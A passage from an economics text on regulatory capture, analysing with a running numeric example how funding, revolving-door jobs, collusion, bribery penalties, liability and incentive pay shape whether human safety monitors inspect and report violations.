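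A monitor with B = 10 would also mislead a legislature that judged it by the number of inspections or catches. It inspects as often as an independent monitor and catches twice as many violators, because there are twice as many to catch. It would therefore look effective even though the expected harm to the public had doubled.

Committing to inspect would help here too, because a monitor whose firms all comply has nothing to report and never incurs B. This works only while B is below 20. Above 20, firms would know that the monitor preferred not to report violations, so it would have to commit to reporting them as well as to inspecting.

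### Who controls the money

B depends on the monitor's expected loss from reporting a violation, which is the amount at stake multiplied by how much reporting raises the chance of losing it. A monitor funded entirely by the industry can therefore still have a B of zero. This expected loss differs a good deal across four common arrangements.

With a compulsory levy, the law fixes the amount and every firm has to pay. The regulator's income is the same whether or not it reports violations, so B is close to zero. B isn't quite zero if the levy is charged per operating plant and a bad report might close one.

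Some firms cannot bargain over the fee but can choose who regulates them. An American bank, for example, can switch from a national charter to a state one and pay its fees to the state regulator instead. B then depends on how easily the firm can switch. B may exceed the firm's own fee, because a strict report can lead other firms to leave as well.

Some regulators instead negotiate their fees with the whole industry every few years, as the American medicines regulator does with drug companies. No single firm can withhold the money over a single report, so the B attached to that report is small. But the industry can ask for something in return, such as faster reviews. Inspectors with less time may miss more, so the funding can weaken oversight by lowering the detection probability d.

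A renewable contract gives the firm the most control, because the firm alone decides whether to renew. Suppose the contract brings the monitor 4 a year more than its staff could earn on other work, and would normally run for another five years, so the monitor has 20 at stake, ignoring interest. If a bad report raises the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, B is 10. Only the surplus over other work counts, so a monitor with clients waiting can charge a large fee and still have a small B. A single-term contract paid in advance would reduce B to the income the monitor expects to lose from other clients who hear that it is strict.

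Public money does not guarantee that B is zero either. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) lists the ways an industry can reward or punish an agency, several of which work through elected officials. Firms contribute to campaigns, and their employees, shareholders and suppliers vote and lobby, as do residents near their plants. A regulator funded wholly from taxes may therefore fear budget cuts if it offends a large employer.

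### Staff who know the industry

People who have worked in an industry know where to look, so hiring them lowers c in the formula and probably raises d. But they may also want to return to it, which raises B. The example shows where this trade-off stops being worthwhile.

Suppose an inspector from the industry needs half the money and time for an inspection, so that c falls from 4 to 2. The violation rate becomes 2 / (0.8 × (20 − B)). With an outsider who has c = 4 and no hope of a job at the firm, the rate is 25 per cent.

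| B of the industry inspector | Violation rate with c = 2 | Compared with the outsider's 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | better |
| 5 | 17% | better |
| 10 | 25% | the same |
| 15 | 50% | worse |
| 17.5 or more | 100% | worse |

Halving the cost of an inspection reduces violations only if B is below 10. In general, the percentage saved on each inspection must exceed B as a percentage of a report's value to the monitor, which is 20 here. If expertise also raised d from 0.8 to 0.9, the industry inspector would be the better choice until B reached about 11. The agency may misjudge the trade-off because the saving appears in its accounts, while B consists of an individual's hopes, which nobody records.

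Critics of the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and firms, usually argue that officials go easy on a possible employer. Laffont and Tirole quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who thought that an officer who was too tough on contractors might hurt his chance of a second career after retirement. They also quote a New York Bar view that the greatest risk is that an official will enforce the rules less aggressively before he leaves. A rule against contacting one's old agency doesn't address that risk.

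Laffont and Tirole note, however, that restrictions on later employment have a drawback, because managers with the right expertise are scarce. If a ban deters them, the agency has to use inspectors with a higher c. A firm may also hire inspectors because they are good at finding faults, perhaps to find its own before the regulator does. Strict inspection then improves their job prospects, and B is negative. With c = 4 and B = −5, the violation rate in the example would fall from 25 to 20 per cent. In several industries, economists have measured whether B is positive or negative.

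If B is positive and the firm uses jobs deliberately, it may do better with jobs than with bribes because jobs are public. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) find this in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, which models repeated dealings. Each regulator can see that the firm hired lenient regulators before, which makes the firm's unspoken promise believable in a way that secret bribes would not. De Chiara and Schwarz also find that a total ban on moving to industry is usually less efficient than a rule that allows or forbids the move depending on what the official reported. For example, the law could let an official take a job at a firm only after reporting against it. That would make B negative by design, but an official might then find fault with a firm that had done nothing wrong.

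### Regulators who avoid complaints

A firm can also raise B without paying anybody, by complaining. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2009) analyses officials who want to serve the public but dislike criticism, and so make decisions that keep interest groups quiet and their own mistakes out of sight.

An earlier version, *Bureaucratic minimal squawk behaviour*, links this to officials' careers. Regulators on fixed terms will soon need another job, so they want to look competent. When a regulator decides against a firm, the firm publicises how good or bad the decision was. When the decision is favourable, the firm has no reason to draw attention to it, so an error probably stays hidden. A regulator who is unsure can therefore protect their reputation by deciding in the firm's favour. The temptation is stronger when terms are shorter, because the regulator will be looking for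 a job sooner.

Leaver tested this on the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies, whose members serve terms of different lengths. Commissions with shorter terms reviewed the companies' rates of return less often, and household electricity prices were higher under them. The ordinary theory of capture suggests the opposite, since a commissioner who serves longer has more time to reach an understanding with the firm. Leaver rejects the capture hypothesis and concludes that the data are consistent with minimal squawk.

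The finding counts against replacing regulators often as a way to prevent capture. It isn't decisive, because states may have chosen their terms of office for reasons that also affect prices, and because it concerns prices and not safety. Safety officials have more reason to be strict, since a lenient decision may lead to an accident that everybody notices, whereas an overgenerous electricity price can go unnoticed for years. In the running example, however, skipping the measures raises the probability of an accident by only 2 percentage points, while the firm is almost certain to complain about a strict decision.

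### The price of silence

Economists have also built formal models of how a firm and its monitor might collude. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985) set out the basic structure, in which a principal employs a supervisor to watch an agent. These could be a legislature, an agency and a firm, but Tirole's main example is a workshop. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer counts the faulty ones in a sample and reports the number to the owner, who sees only that the parts were delivered.

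If the engineer and the worker cannot make secret payments to each other, the owner can pay the engineer the same salary whatever the report. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, so the owner can safely base the worker's pay on the report.

The worker loses money for every fault the engineer reports, so if the two can make a secret deal, the engineer can report fewer faults and they can share the money the worker saves. The worker then has no reason to be careful, the reports contain no information, and the owner would do better not to employ the engineer. Tirole points out that this result is extreme because the owner sees only the reports. If the owner could also observe some outcome related to quality, the engineer's pay could depend on it. For safety, the obvious outcome is an accident, but where accidents are rare, a monitor can be lax for years before one happens.

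Tirole thinks the supervisor's secret reward will seldom be money, because money is too easy to use as evidence. A contractor caught bribing an official is in trouble, but one that hires the official afterwards can always say it wanted the official's talent. Workers can return a foreman's favour by not striking, and defence contractors have taken the blame for failures by government staff. These favours depend on trust, which takes time to build, so Tirole expects collusion to grow with the length of the relationship. The supervisor is also more likely to side with the agent than with the principal, because the agent knows what happened and can tell whether the supervisor kept the bargain, while the principal may have to watch for a long time to find out.

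The risk of collusion between supervisors and those they oversee explains why organizations move managers between jobs, hire outside consultants and give junior officials strict rules instead of discretion. But these practices have drawbacks. A supervisor who moves every two years takes away the knowledge that made inspections cheap, and a strict rule cannot allow for facts that only the supervisor knows. Tirole considers consultants almost free of secret transfers because their dealings with each firm are short, but they keep that advantage only if they do not hope for repeat business from the firm they examine.

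Laffont and Tirole applied the same reasoning to a regulated monopoly, in a paper published as a journal article in 1991. Congress decides what to pay the firm and what price it may charge, without knowing whether its technology is cheap or costly to run. The agency sometimes finds out. It can hide what it has learned by claiming to have found nothing, but it cannot forge evidence. A low-cost firm that passes for a high-cost one keeps an extra profit, which economists call an informational rent, so it would pay the agency for silence. It has to do so in roundabout ways, and a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $(1 + λ). Congress can therefore keep the agency honest if

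(1 + λ) × (agency's reward for reporting) ≥ firm's gain from silence.

In the running example, a firm caught by an inspector would gain 20 from the inspector's silence, the 2 it saved on safety plus the fine of 18. If λ is 0.25, the firm can give the inspector at most 16 in benefits. An inspector who did not care about accidents would need a reward of at least 16 for each report. One who counted an accident as a loss of 100 would need 14, because each report also reduces the expected loss from accidents by 2. Raising the fine to 38 would double what the firm could offer, to 32. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png later studied how to pay an inspector who may take bribes and also chooses how hard to look.

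Rewards on this scale are expensive, and Laffont and Tirole show that Congress will also try to reduce what the firm can gain from the agency's silence. When the agency claims to have found nothing, Congress gives a high-cost firm weaker incentives to cut its costs than it otherwise would. A low-cost firm then profits less from posing as a high-cost one, so it has less to protect with favours. In the resulting equilibrium nobody pays a bribe, but consumers still pay for the possibility of one through higher prices, taxpayers fund the agency's rewards, and the low-cost firm earns less than it would if it could not influence the agency. Laffont and Tirole therefore suspect that visible collusion is only the "tip of the iceberg" and that most of the cost lies in the arrangements that prevent it.

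Pressure from the firm's opponents does not necessarily cancel its influence. Laffont and Tirole add environmentalists who want the firm to produce less because production pollutes. A high-cost firm produces less when Congress is uninformed, so the environmentalists, too, would pay the agency to hide some of what it finds. To weaken this motive, Congress lets the firm produce more when the agency reports nothing. This restores some of the incentives that Congress had weakened and raises a low-cost firm's rent. The result assumes that Congress cannot shut the firm down. If it can, strong environmentalists may well hurt the firm.

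Both models concern the decision to report. Tirole takes the supervisor's effort as given, and Laffont and Tirole take as given the agency's chance of learning the truth. The models therefore leave out a drawback of the fixed salary. It removes the reason to lie, but a monitor that must pay c for every inspection and receives the same salary regardless has no reason to look. A reward for each reported violation helps with both decisions, because it offsets B in the formula for looking. With B = 17, a reward of 17 would bring the violation rate back to 25 per cent. But the reward is safe only if monitors cannot forge evidence, because a monitor that could would be able to threaten innocent firms.

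Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extend Tirole's model to include a firm that pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. The running example suggests why this bargain might be easier to reach than one to hide a violation. After an inspector has found a violation, silence would cost the public-spirited regulator 20 in expected accident losses, and the firm can offer only 16, so the regulator refuses. Before a visit to a firm that is certainly violating, the regulator gives up 16 in expected benefits by staying away but saves the 4 that the visit would cost, so it needs 12. The firm would pay up to 16 to avoid the visit, which is worth 12.8 to the regulator after the cost of the roundabout payment, so the regulator agrees. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore collusion to stop monitoring if supervision is likely to produce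 information cheaply.

Albino, Hu and Bar-Yam (2013) argue in *Corporations and Regulators* that such bargains must be widespread. In their model, a deal is possible whenever the firm's benefit exceeds the regulator's cost. They estimate that cost by multiplying the risk of detection by what the regulator personally stands to lose, then adding an allowance for integrity. Firms can gain billions, while an official seldom has more to lose than a career and some savings. They expect less capture where the harm is easy to see. An official who protected a producer of contaminated food would face customer deaths and press scrutiny within weeks, but few people could tell that a rule on complex derivatives favoured a bank.

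The comparison of sizes shows only that both sides could gain. Treating it as evidence that they did would be the step from suspicion to proof that Carpenter and Moss complain about. Albino and colleagues themselves note that without communication neither side would trust the other to deliver, since the regulator could take the money and decide as before. The size of the firm's benefit may matter less than whether the two sides deal with each other long enough to make their promises credible.

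### A regulator that overvalues profits

Modelling every favour and promise is laborious, so *Modeling the Choice Between Regulation and Liability in Terms of Social Welfare*, by Boyer and Porrini, represents capture with a single parameter, K. The captured regulator has the same goals as a good regulator, except that it counts each dollar of the firm's informational rent as K dollars, where K is greater than 1. This covers sympathy and a shared outlook as well as hopes of a job. It also allows a direct comparison between a captured regulator and the main alternative, liability.

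This liability also falls on the firm's lender, so a bank has to pay whatever a bankrupt borrower cannot. The lender therefore counts the whole harm of an accident but gives no weight to the firm's rent, because the borrower keeps that money. Nobody can observe how careful the firm is. Because an accident bankrupts it, fines can't deter it enough, and the only way to make it careful is to leave it a profit that it would lose after an accident. If care raises the chance of avoiding an accident from 90 to 95 per cent, that profit has to be 18 times the cost of the care.

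The table applies Boyer and Porrini's formulas to the values in their illustrations. An accident causes damage of 20, care lowers its probability to 5 per cent, K is 1.2, and each dollar of tax revenue costs society $1.30 because taxes distort the economy. In the last column, the firm is so dangerous without care that it should operate carefully or not at all.

| Who decides | Weight on the firm's rent | Requires care if it costs at most (10% accident risk without it) | Lets the firm operate if care costs at most (30% accident risk without it) |
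|---|---|---|---|
| lender under liability | 0 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| unbiased regulator | 1 | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| captured regulator | 1.2 | 0.42 | 1.23 |

The captured regulator demands too much care, whereas the usual complaint is that captured regulators demand too little. The firm receives its rent only when it is required to be careful, so a regulator that values the firm's profits requires care even when it costs more than it is worth. The regulator also lets too many dangerous firms operate. The lender, by contrast, requires too little care and refuses to finance some businesses that would make society better off.

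Even a captured regulator can therefore be better than liability. In the third column, only the captured regulator makes the right choice when care costs between 0.05 and 0.19. Between 0.19 and 0.42, the lender does. Regulation tends to work better when care is cheap and the tax system is efficient, and liability when care is expensive and capture is strong. Increasing K does no harm while care costs less than 0.19, because an unbiased regulator would require the care too.

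These conclusions depend on how the firm gets its profit. In Boyer and Porrini's model, the regulator writes the firm's financial contract and has to let it earn money for being careful. In the running example, the firm gains its 2 by being careless, so a regulator that overvalued profits would care less about violations and inspect less. Safety rules that firms must obey at their own expense are more like the running example. The finding about too much care is more relevant to industries that the government finances or whose precautions it pays for.

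The lender in the model is also more exposed to liability than most real lenders. *Law versus Regulation* (Boyer and Porrini, 2000) recounts how American courts repeatedly held banks liable under a 1980 law for cleaning up their borrowers' polluted sites. But a 1996 Act exempted lenders that take no part in managing the site, and the European Commission proposed a similar exemption in 2000. A lender that can avoid liability by staying out of management has less reason to check how careful the borrower is, and much of the harm again goes uncounted.

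## How large the regulator's loss from an accident should be

In the running example (invented figures, in millions of dollars), a regulator that counts an accident as a loss of 1,000, the whole harm to society, still tolerates violations at a quarter of firms. A regulator that counts it as 100 never inspects. A legislature that wants fewer violations could try to make accidents hurt the regulator more. It could write a stricter mandate, appoint people who care more about safety, tie pay to results or make the monitor liable for harm. How far it has to go follows from the condition under which a monitor finds it worthwhile to look:

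u × d × [(fall in accident probability) × L − B] ≥ c.

Suppose the legislature wants a violation rate no higher than some target u. Inspecting must then still be worth its cost at that rate. Solving for L gives the required loss:

L = (B + c / (u × d)) / (fall in accident probability).

The monitor spends c / (u × d) for each violation it finds. If 5 per cent of firms violate and inspectors notice 80 per cent of violations, one inspection in 25 finds a violation. At 4 per inspection, each discovery costs 100. Each discovery lowers the probability of an accident by 0.02, so the monitor must count an accident as a loss of 100 / 0.02 = 5,000, which is five times the harm the accident causes.

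| Target violation rate | Inspections per violation found | L needed with B = 0 | L needed with B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the monitor only just inspects) | 1.25 | 250 | 400 |
| 25% | 5 | 1,000 | 1,150 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 2,500 | 2,650 |
| 5% | 25 | 5,000 | 5,150 |
| 1% | 125 | 25,000 | 25,150 |

A dependence cost of 3 adds 150 to the required loss at every target. This is a large proportional increase for a monitor on the edge of not inspecting at all, but a very small one for a monitor that already aims at 5 per cent.

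If an accident is more harmful but proportionally less likely, the regulator's loss must rise in proportion to the harm. For example, if the measures prevented an accident ten times as harmful and one-tenth as likely, the 5 per cent target would still require a loss of five times the harm, which would now be 50,000.

### Why caring as much as society is not enough

A regulator that cannot commit to inspections in advance decides whether to send an inspector after the firm has already installed or skipped the measures. It therefore ignores deterrence, although deterrence is most of what society gets from inspections. Exaggerating L, the regulator's loss from an accident, compensates by making it worth more to the regulator to catch the few violations that inspectors find.

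The stricter regulator does not inspect more often, because the inspection rate of 12.5 per cent does not depend on L. But with L at 5,000, it is still willing to send inspectors when only five firms in a hundred violate. Firms know this, so fewer of them skip measures. The expected harm to the public from skipped measures falls from 4.5 to 0.9 per firm, while spending on inspections stays at 0.5.

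A regulator that can commit brings violations down to zero with an L of only 25. Without commitment, no finite loss does this. The required loss of 5,000 therefore shows how much a regulator must care about accidents when it can't make a believable promise.

### Appointing a regulator stricter than the public

Governments can benefit from handing a decision to someone who does not share their priorities. In the best-known argument for this, Kenneth Rogoff showed in 1985 that policy makers can gain from a central banker who puts too much weight on controlling inflation relative to unemployment. A banker with ordinary priorities would be tempted to allow some inflation to create jobs, and people who foresee this raise wages and prices in advance. They have less reason to do so if they know the banker dislikes inflation more than they do.

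*Delegation, Commitment, and the Regulatory Mandate* (Besanko and Spulber, 1992) applied this reasoning to environmental regulation. According to the summary in *Consumer Standards as a Strategic Device to Mitigate Ratchet Effects* (Fiocco and Strausz, 2012), an agency that cannot credibly commit to enforcing a standard should have a mandate that weighs profits differently than policy makers do.

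In the running example, the safety measures prevent 20 of expected harm and cost the firm 6. A regulator that gave everyone's gains and losses equal weight would value correcting a violation at 14, and the violation rate would settle at 4 / (0.8 × 14), or about 36 per cent. A regulator told to ignore the firm's costs would value it at 20, and the rate would be 25 per cent. The narrower mandate gives society a better result here, even when the firm's costs are counted, because the regulator becomes willing to inspect when violations are rarer.

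The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. According to Fiocco and Strausz, Besanko and Spulber found that its direction depends on whether the actions of the regulator and the firm are complements or substitutes in the firm's profits. Roughly, they are complements if more effort by the regulator makes the firm's own effort more profitable. Inspections and safety measures are complements in this sense, since a firm has more to gain from complying when inspectors are likely to come. But if the regulator's inspectors search for faults and tell the firm about them without fining it, the firm can save money by searching less itself. A regulator that searched more would then lead the firm to search less, so the legislature might do better with one that gives profits more weight and searches less.

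Merger control resembles the inspection game more closely. In a 1993 companion paper, Besanko and Spulber modelled an antitrust authority that cannot commit, before firms propose mergers, to a rule for challenging them. The authority judges each proposal on its merits and overlooks how its leniency affects which mergers firms propose next, so it approves too many. Giving consumers more weight in its mandate makes it challenge mergers more often and improves welfare.

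Fiocco and Strausz study price regulation. A monopolist knows whether its costs are low or high, but the regulator does not, and the regulator can make offers for only one period at a time. If the firm claims high costs in the first period, the regulator is tempted to offer it a generous price in the second, because the service is worth more than even the high cost. A low-cost firm therefore gains from lying, and the regulator has to pay it more to be honest. A regulator that cares only about consumers is less willing to offer the generous price, because it places no value on profits that might go to a liar, so lying becomes less attractive.

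A tough, consumer-minded regulator sometimes turns away a firm whose costs really are high, even though its service would have been worth buying. Fiocco and Strausz conclude that the tough mandate is best if low-cost firms are relatively likely and that an unbiased regulator is best otherwise. They find no case for a lenient one. Leniency has some intuitive appeal, because a firm would admit to low costs more readily if it trusted the regulator to let it keep some of the gain. In *Delegation and the Ratchet Effect*, Currie, Levine and Rickman (1999) ask whether regulators should be pro-industry, using a model where the government reimburses a supplier's costs.

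Some real mandates lean towards consumers. British law requires the water regulator to "further the consumer objective", but also to make sure that companies can finance their work. The energy regulator, Ofgem, says its first priority is protecting consumers. Both are price regulators, however, and a mandate may not change how an official privately feels about an accident.

A legislature can also change the official's incentives without changing the official's feelings. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, consider a government that audits tax returns. It would like to promise in advance how it will divide its audits among taxpayers, but the public never sees the detailed division, so only promises about totals are believable. If the government runs the audits itself and commits to those totals, it does worse than it would with a full promise. Melumad and Mookherjee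 show that it can do as well as with the full promise if it delegates the audits to a manager and pays the manager by a simple formula based on the same totals. The government and the manager have the same public information, but the manager follows the formula, while the government would be free to change its mind.

Outsiders can count safety inspections, so the legislature could pay the monitor for each one. Suppose it pays 3.5 per inspection, which cuts the monitor's own cost from 4 to 0.5. The loss L needed for a 5 per cent violation rate then falls from 5,000 to 625, which is less than the harm an accident does to society. But payment per visit encourages hurried visits. If hurrying reduced the detection probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the required L would return to 5,000.

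Paying enforcers for each violation they find would reward thoroughness, but they would foresee that strong deterrence would reduce their income. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* traces this problem to work by A. Mitchell Polinsky in 1980 and argues that the authority may be unable to get such enforcers to monitor intensively.

### Paying bank examiners for results

An article published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, proposes giving bank examiners a personal stake in the banks they examine. American examiners earn fixed salaries that depend mainly on seniority, and civil service rules make them hard to dismiss. They lose little when a bank fails, and they avoid a lot of unpleasantness by not confronting its managers.

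The article's main example is Washington Mutual, at the time the largest bank ever to fail in the United States. Examiners spent more than 100,000 hours on the bank in the three years before its collapse in 2008, and they rated it "fundamentally sound" until six days before it failed. Inspectors general who reviewed this and other failures found that examiners had generally identified the problems well in advance but had not acted forcefully enough. In the model's terms, the examiners' L was too small to outweigh what they stood to lose by acting, which a high B would increase. The obstacle was not c, because they had already looked.

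Under the proposal, part of an examiner's pay would come from "phantom" securities, which are payments tied to the market prices of bank debt and shares that the examiner doesn't own. Most of the value would follow the bank's debt, because shareholders can gain from a risky bet that succeeds, while lenders get back only what they are owed and lose money if the bank can't pay. A smaller part would follow the bank's shares, to discourage examiners from stopping every risk. Each award would mature after perhaps three to five years, and examiners would hold several at once, so they would gain little by pushing up the price for a few weeks. The agency would compare the bank's securities with those of other banks to remove the effect of general market movements.

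The article adds a bonus for timing, because regulators tend to take over failing banks too late. An examiner would earn more when the takeover left smaller losses for the federal deposit insurance fund. Nobody can observe what the losses would have been on another date, so the agency would have to estimate them from the bank's loans and deposits and from past failures. The agency might also penalise an examiner whose takeover cost the fund nothing, since that could mean the bank was healthy enough to survive.

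Linking an examiner's pay to the price of a bank's debt avoids the need for an enormous L. A bank may go years without failing, but the price of its debt can fall as soon as investors notice more risk, so the examiner takes many small losses instead of one very large one. But this works only if investors can see the risk, and examiners' findings are secret. The price may also barely move if investors expect the government to rescue the bank. Factories, oil rigs and most other hazards have no traded security that tracks their safety, and the Cato Institute article itself describes banking as unusually suitable because good measures of performance exist.

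The article argues that incentive pay for examiners matters at exactly the banks that take excessive risks, because an examiner can make a difference there. This answers a possible objection that the pay would depend mostly on luck, since managers affect a bank's value far more than an examiner does. The article gives more weight to the concern that money will weaken examiners' public spirit, an effect that social scientists have found in experiments. Three bank regulators paid nearly $20 million in retention and performance bonuses between 2003 and 2006, just before the crisis. The article calls such bonuses a poor substitute for its scheme, because agencies award them at their own discretion and don't take them back when a bank fails. It doesn't report any trial of the scheme.

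### Liability for several monitors

A legislature could instead make monitors pay victims. This becomes complicated when several monitors could each have prevented the harm. For example, between 1941 and 1971, about 200 drug companies sold DES, a medicine meant to prevent miscarriage. DES caused cancer in daughters of women who took it. Any one of the companies could have prevented the harm by discovering the risk.

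If courts divide the damages equally, each monitor counts only its own share when it decides how carefully to look. In the running example, two monitors would each face a loss of 500, and a lone monitor with L = 500 would tolerate violations at half of firms. Making each monitor pay the full 1,000 would restore its incentive, but the monitors together would then pay twice the harm. *Safety Regulation and Monitor Liability* (Feess and Hege, 2001) excludes such punitive damages, partly because they discourage useful activities. Courts could hold careless monitors liable if they knew what careful monitoring would have cost each party, but they usually lack the information that monitors have about their own costs.

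Feess and Hege propose a rule under which the payments always add up to the harm, while each monitor still expects to bear the full cost of its own carelessness. With two monitors, the first pays

The regulator's loss from an accident should be (harm / 2) × [1 + (expected miss rate of the second / actual miss rate of the second) − (expected miss rate of the first / actual miss rate of the first)].

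The second monitor pays an amount given by the same formula, with the two monitors' roles swapped. A miss rate is the probability that a monitor overlooks a fault, and harm occurs only if both monitors overlook it.

Suppose harm is 1,000 and the court expects each monitor to miss 20 per cent of faults. If both perform as expected, each pays 500 after an accident. If the first actually misses 40 per cent, its last ratio falls to 0.5, so it pays 750 and the other pays 250. For each fault, the careless monitor's expected payment rises from 0.2 × 0.2 × 500 = 20 to 0.4 × 0.2 × 750 = 60. Expected harm to the public also rises by 40, from 40 to 80. Under an equal split, carelessness would have raised the monitor's expected payment by only 20.

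The court needs to estimate only how each monitor's care compared with what it should have been, and only for the accident that happened. Feess and Hege suggest comparing how often a monitor carried out checks with how often it was supposed to. The rule suits cases where every independent layer of checking has to fail before anyone is hurt, as is often true of air accidents. It is much more complicated when the monitors' efforts interact in other ways, because a single monitor then has no miss rate of its own.

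The rule can require payments that few auditors could afford. If the first monitor missed only 5 per cent of faults, it would receive 1,000 after an accident, and the second would owe 2,000 even though it had been as careful as the court expected. The rule also makes each monitor act as if L were 1,000, the true harm. This prevents monitors from relying on each other too much, but firms in the running example would still violate 25 per cent of the time.

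### Refusing too much and hiding mistakes

A large L makes a monitor more willing to look, but also more reluctant to approve anything. Suppose a monitor with L = 5,000 has to decide whether to allow an activity worth 15 to society. The firm is certain to take all the required measures, but a 0.5 per cent risk of an accident remains. Expected harm is 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, so society would gain 10 from the activity. The monitor expects to lose 0.005 × 5,000 = 25, so it refuses even if it counts the full benefit of 15. It would refuse defensively in this way at any L above 3,000. A monitor that gets no credit for useful activities, as is common, would refuse at a much lower L.

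The Cato Institute article defends examiners' job security partly because an examiner who might lose a job over a bank failure would try to make sure that the bank took hardly any risk. The public would then have less access to credit.

The monitor's loss works better if it applies only to accidents that follow a missed violation. In the example, the monitor would then lose nothing from an accident at a firm that had taken every measure, so it would have no reason to block the activity. The required loss is also smaller. A violating firm has a 2.5 per cent chance of an accident, which is the 0.5 per cent that remains even with the measures plus the 2 per cent they would have removed. Catching the violation now spares the monitor that entire risk, so an L of 4,000 is enough to keep violations at 5 per cent.

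Someone must then find out after each accident whether the firm had been breaking the rules, and a fire or explosion may have destroyed the evidence. The monitor also has no reason to look for dangers that the rules don't mention. This is a serious weakness for new technologies, where rule-writers are likely to have missed some dangers.

Large losses also encourage concealment. Suppose a monitor approved a firm last year and discovers this year that the firm was already skipping the measures then. Admitting the mistake would cost the monitor 120 in penalties and reputation. Even with L at 5,000, a report reduces its expected accident loss by only 0.02 × 5,000 = 100, so it keeps quiet. The penalty for having missed a violation now discourages reporting as a dependence cost does, but it arises from the monitor's own mistake. Bank regulators face a similar temptation, because taking over a failing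 bank may draw attention to their earlier failure to intervene. A smaller penalty for mistakes that monitors report themselves would reduce the problem, but it would also reduce the expected penalty for missing a violation in the first place.

After an accident, the monitor and the firm may both want to blame something other than a violation. The larger L is, the more the monitor would give up to make that explanation believable.

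### Penalties for bribery and rewards for reporting

Penalties for corrupt inspectors can also backfire. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) studies an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and may take bribes, and finds that a higher penalty for corruption may increase pollution. *Information, Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* (Garoupa and Jellal, 2002) explains that the penalty reduces the incentive to monitor. A corrupt inspector has a reason to look for polluters because only polluters have a reason to offer bribes.

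To see the effect in the running example, suppose the inspector doesn't care about accidents. A firm caught violating would gain 20 if the inspector stayed silent, and the firm and the inspector split any joint gain equally. For simplicity, assume that disguising a bribe costs nothing.

| Inspector's expected penalty for taking a bribe | Reward for a report | Bribe | Inspector's net gain from finding a violation | Violation rate |
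|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 63% |
| 20 | 0 | none | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 20 | none | 20 | 25% |

With a penalty of 4, the firm has to pay a larger bribe to cover the inspector's risk, but the inspector keeps less of it on average. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if violations are more common. A penalty of 20 stops the bribes but also removes the inspector's reason to inspect. Violations fall only when a legitimate reward replaces the bribe.

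Mookherjee and Png find bribery an inefficient way to encourage monitoring and recommend eliminating it. In the example, the safety measures are installed if the inspector reports the violation honestly, but not if he takes a bribe. A modest increase in the penalty is dangerous if it weakens the inspector's motive to monitor without ending the bribes.

Rewards also have a drawback when inspectors can invent violations. *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) shows that framing innocent people weakens deterrence, because it reduces the benefit of obeying the law. In its example, an offence does $1,500 of harm, offenders face an 11 per cent chance of detection, and the fine is $10,000. Without corruption, people commit the offence only if they gain more than $1,100 from it. With corruption, an offender who is caught pays a bribe of $7,000 instead of the fine, and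 an innocent person has a 3.3 per cent chance of having to pay the same amount to an inspector who threatens a false report. As a result, people commit the offence if they gain more than $539 from it.

A reward can be high enough to stop bribery or low enough to make false reports unprofitable, but often not both. Framing becomes profitable when the reward exceeds

(chance of exposing a false report × inspector's wealth) / (1 − chance of exposing a false report),

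because an inspector can't pay a fine larger than everything they own. In the running example, let the inspector's wealth be 1 and let the state expose a fifth of false reports and a fifth of bribes. Framing then pays once the reward is above 0.25. A firm caught bribing loses the same 20 as one that an inspector reports, so the reward needed to end bribery is 20 − 0.2 × (20 + 1) = 15.8. Any reward between these figures leaves some bribery and still allows inspectors to threaten honest firms.

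Polinsky and Shavell show that the best reward is at either its upper or its lower limit. The upper limit seems more suitable where the evidence is physical, such as a missing valve that anyone can check, and the lower limit where a violation is largely a matter of the inspector's judgement. They also conclude, to their own surprise, that the state should not punish extortion. Punishing it would either raise what innocent people pay or lead inspectors to file the false reports they would otherwise only threaten, which is worse.

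The firm's own fine also affects bribery. In Garoupa and Jellal's model, a firm doesn't know how much a particular inspector would mind being corrupt, so some attempted bribes fail. A higher fine for the violation makes firms willing to offer more, so more inspectors accept. If detecting violations is cheaper than detecting bribes, the state may do better with a fine below the maximum and a heavier penalty on those who bribe.

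### Monitors with too little to lose

A monitor can lose no more to liability and fines than the assets it has. Suppose a private auditor has assets of 50, and a court would hold it liable for the whole harm of 1,000. The auditor would pay 50 and close. Inspecting a firm that is certain to be violating therefore saves the auditor at most 0.8 × 0.02 × 50 = 0.8. Since an inspection costs 4, the auditor never inspects, even if B is zero. Raising its liability to 5,000 would make no difference, because the auditor is judgment-proof, like the small firms that Shavell and others worried about.

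The auditor would inspect firms only if it stood to lose at least 250 from an accident. Becker and Stigler suggested in 1974 that enforcers post bonds, which would put more of the auditor's money at risk if it could raise the funds. Mandatory insurance could compensate victims, but the auditor would still need a reason to inspect, such as a premium that depends on how carefully it does so.

An auditor can have future profits at stake instead of cash. If an accident would also cost it 200 in future profits, its L is 250 and it begins to inspect firms that are certain to be violating. But if clients leave after strict reports, those future profits also raise B, and each additional 1 of B adds 50 to the L the auditor needs.

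Making small losses frequent works better than threatening a judgment-proof auditor with a huge one. In a back-check, a second, independent inspector tests whether the first was accurate. Suppose back-checks catch half the violations that the auditor misses, and each one caught costs the auditor 50. Finding a violation itself then saves it 0.5 × 50 = 25 in expected penalties. With B = 3, and ignoring the small additional loss from accidents, the auditor looks if

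u × 0.8 × (25 − 3) ≥ 4,

so violations fall from 100 per cent to about 23 per cent. The auditor has no more assets than before. The extra accident risk from a missed violation is only one in 50, whereas a back-check exposes the miss half the time. These back-checks have the same effect as an accident loss of 1,250, which the auditor could never pay.

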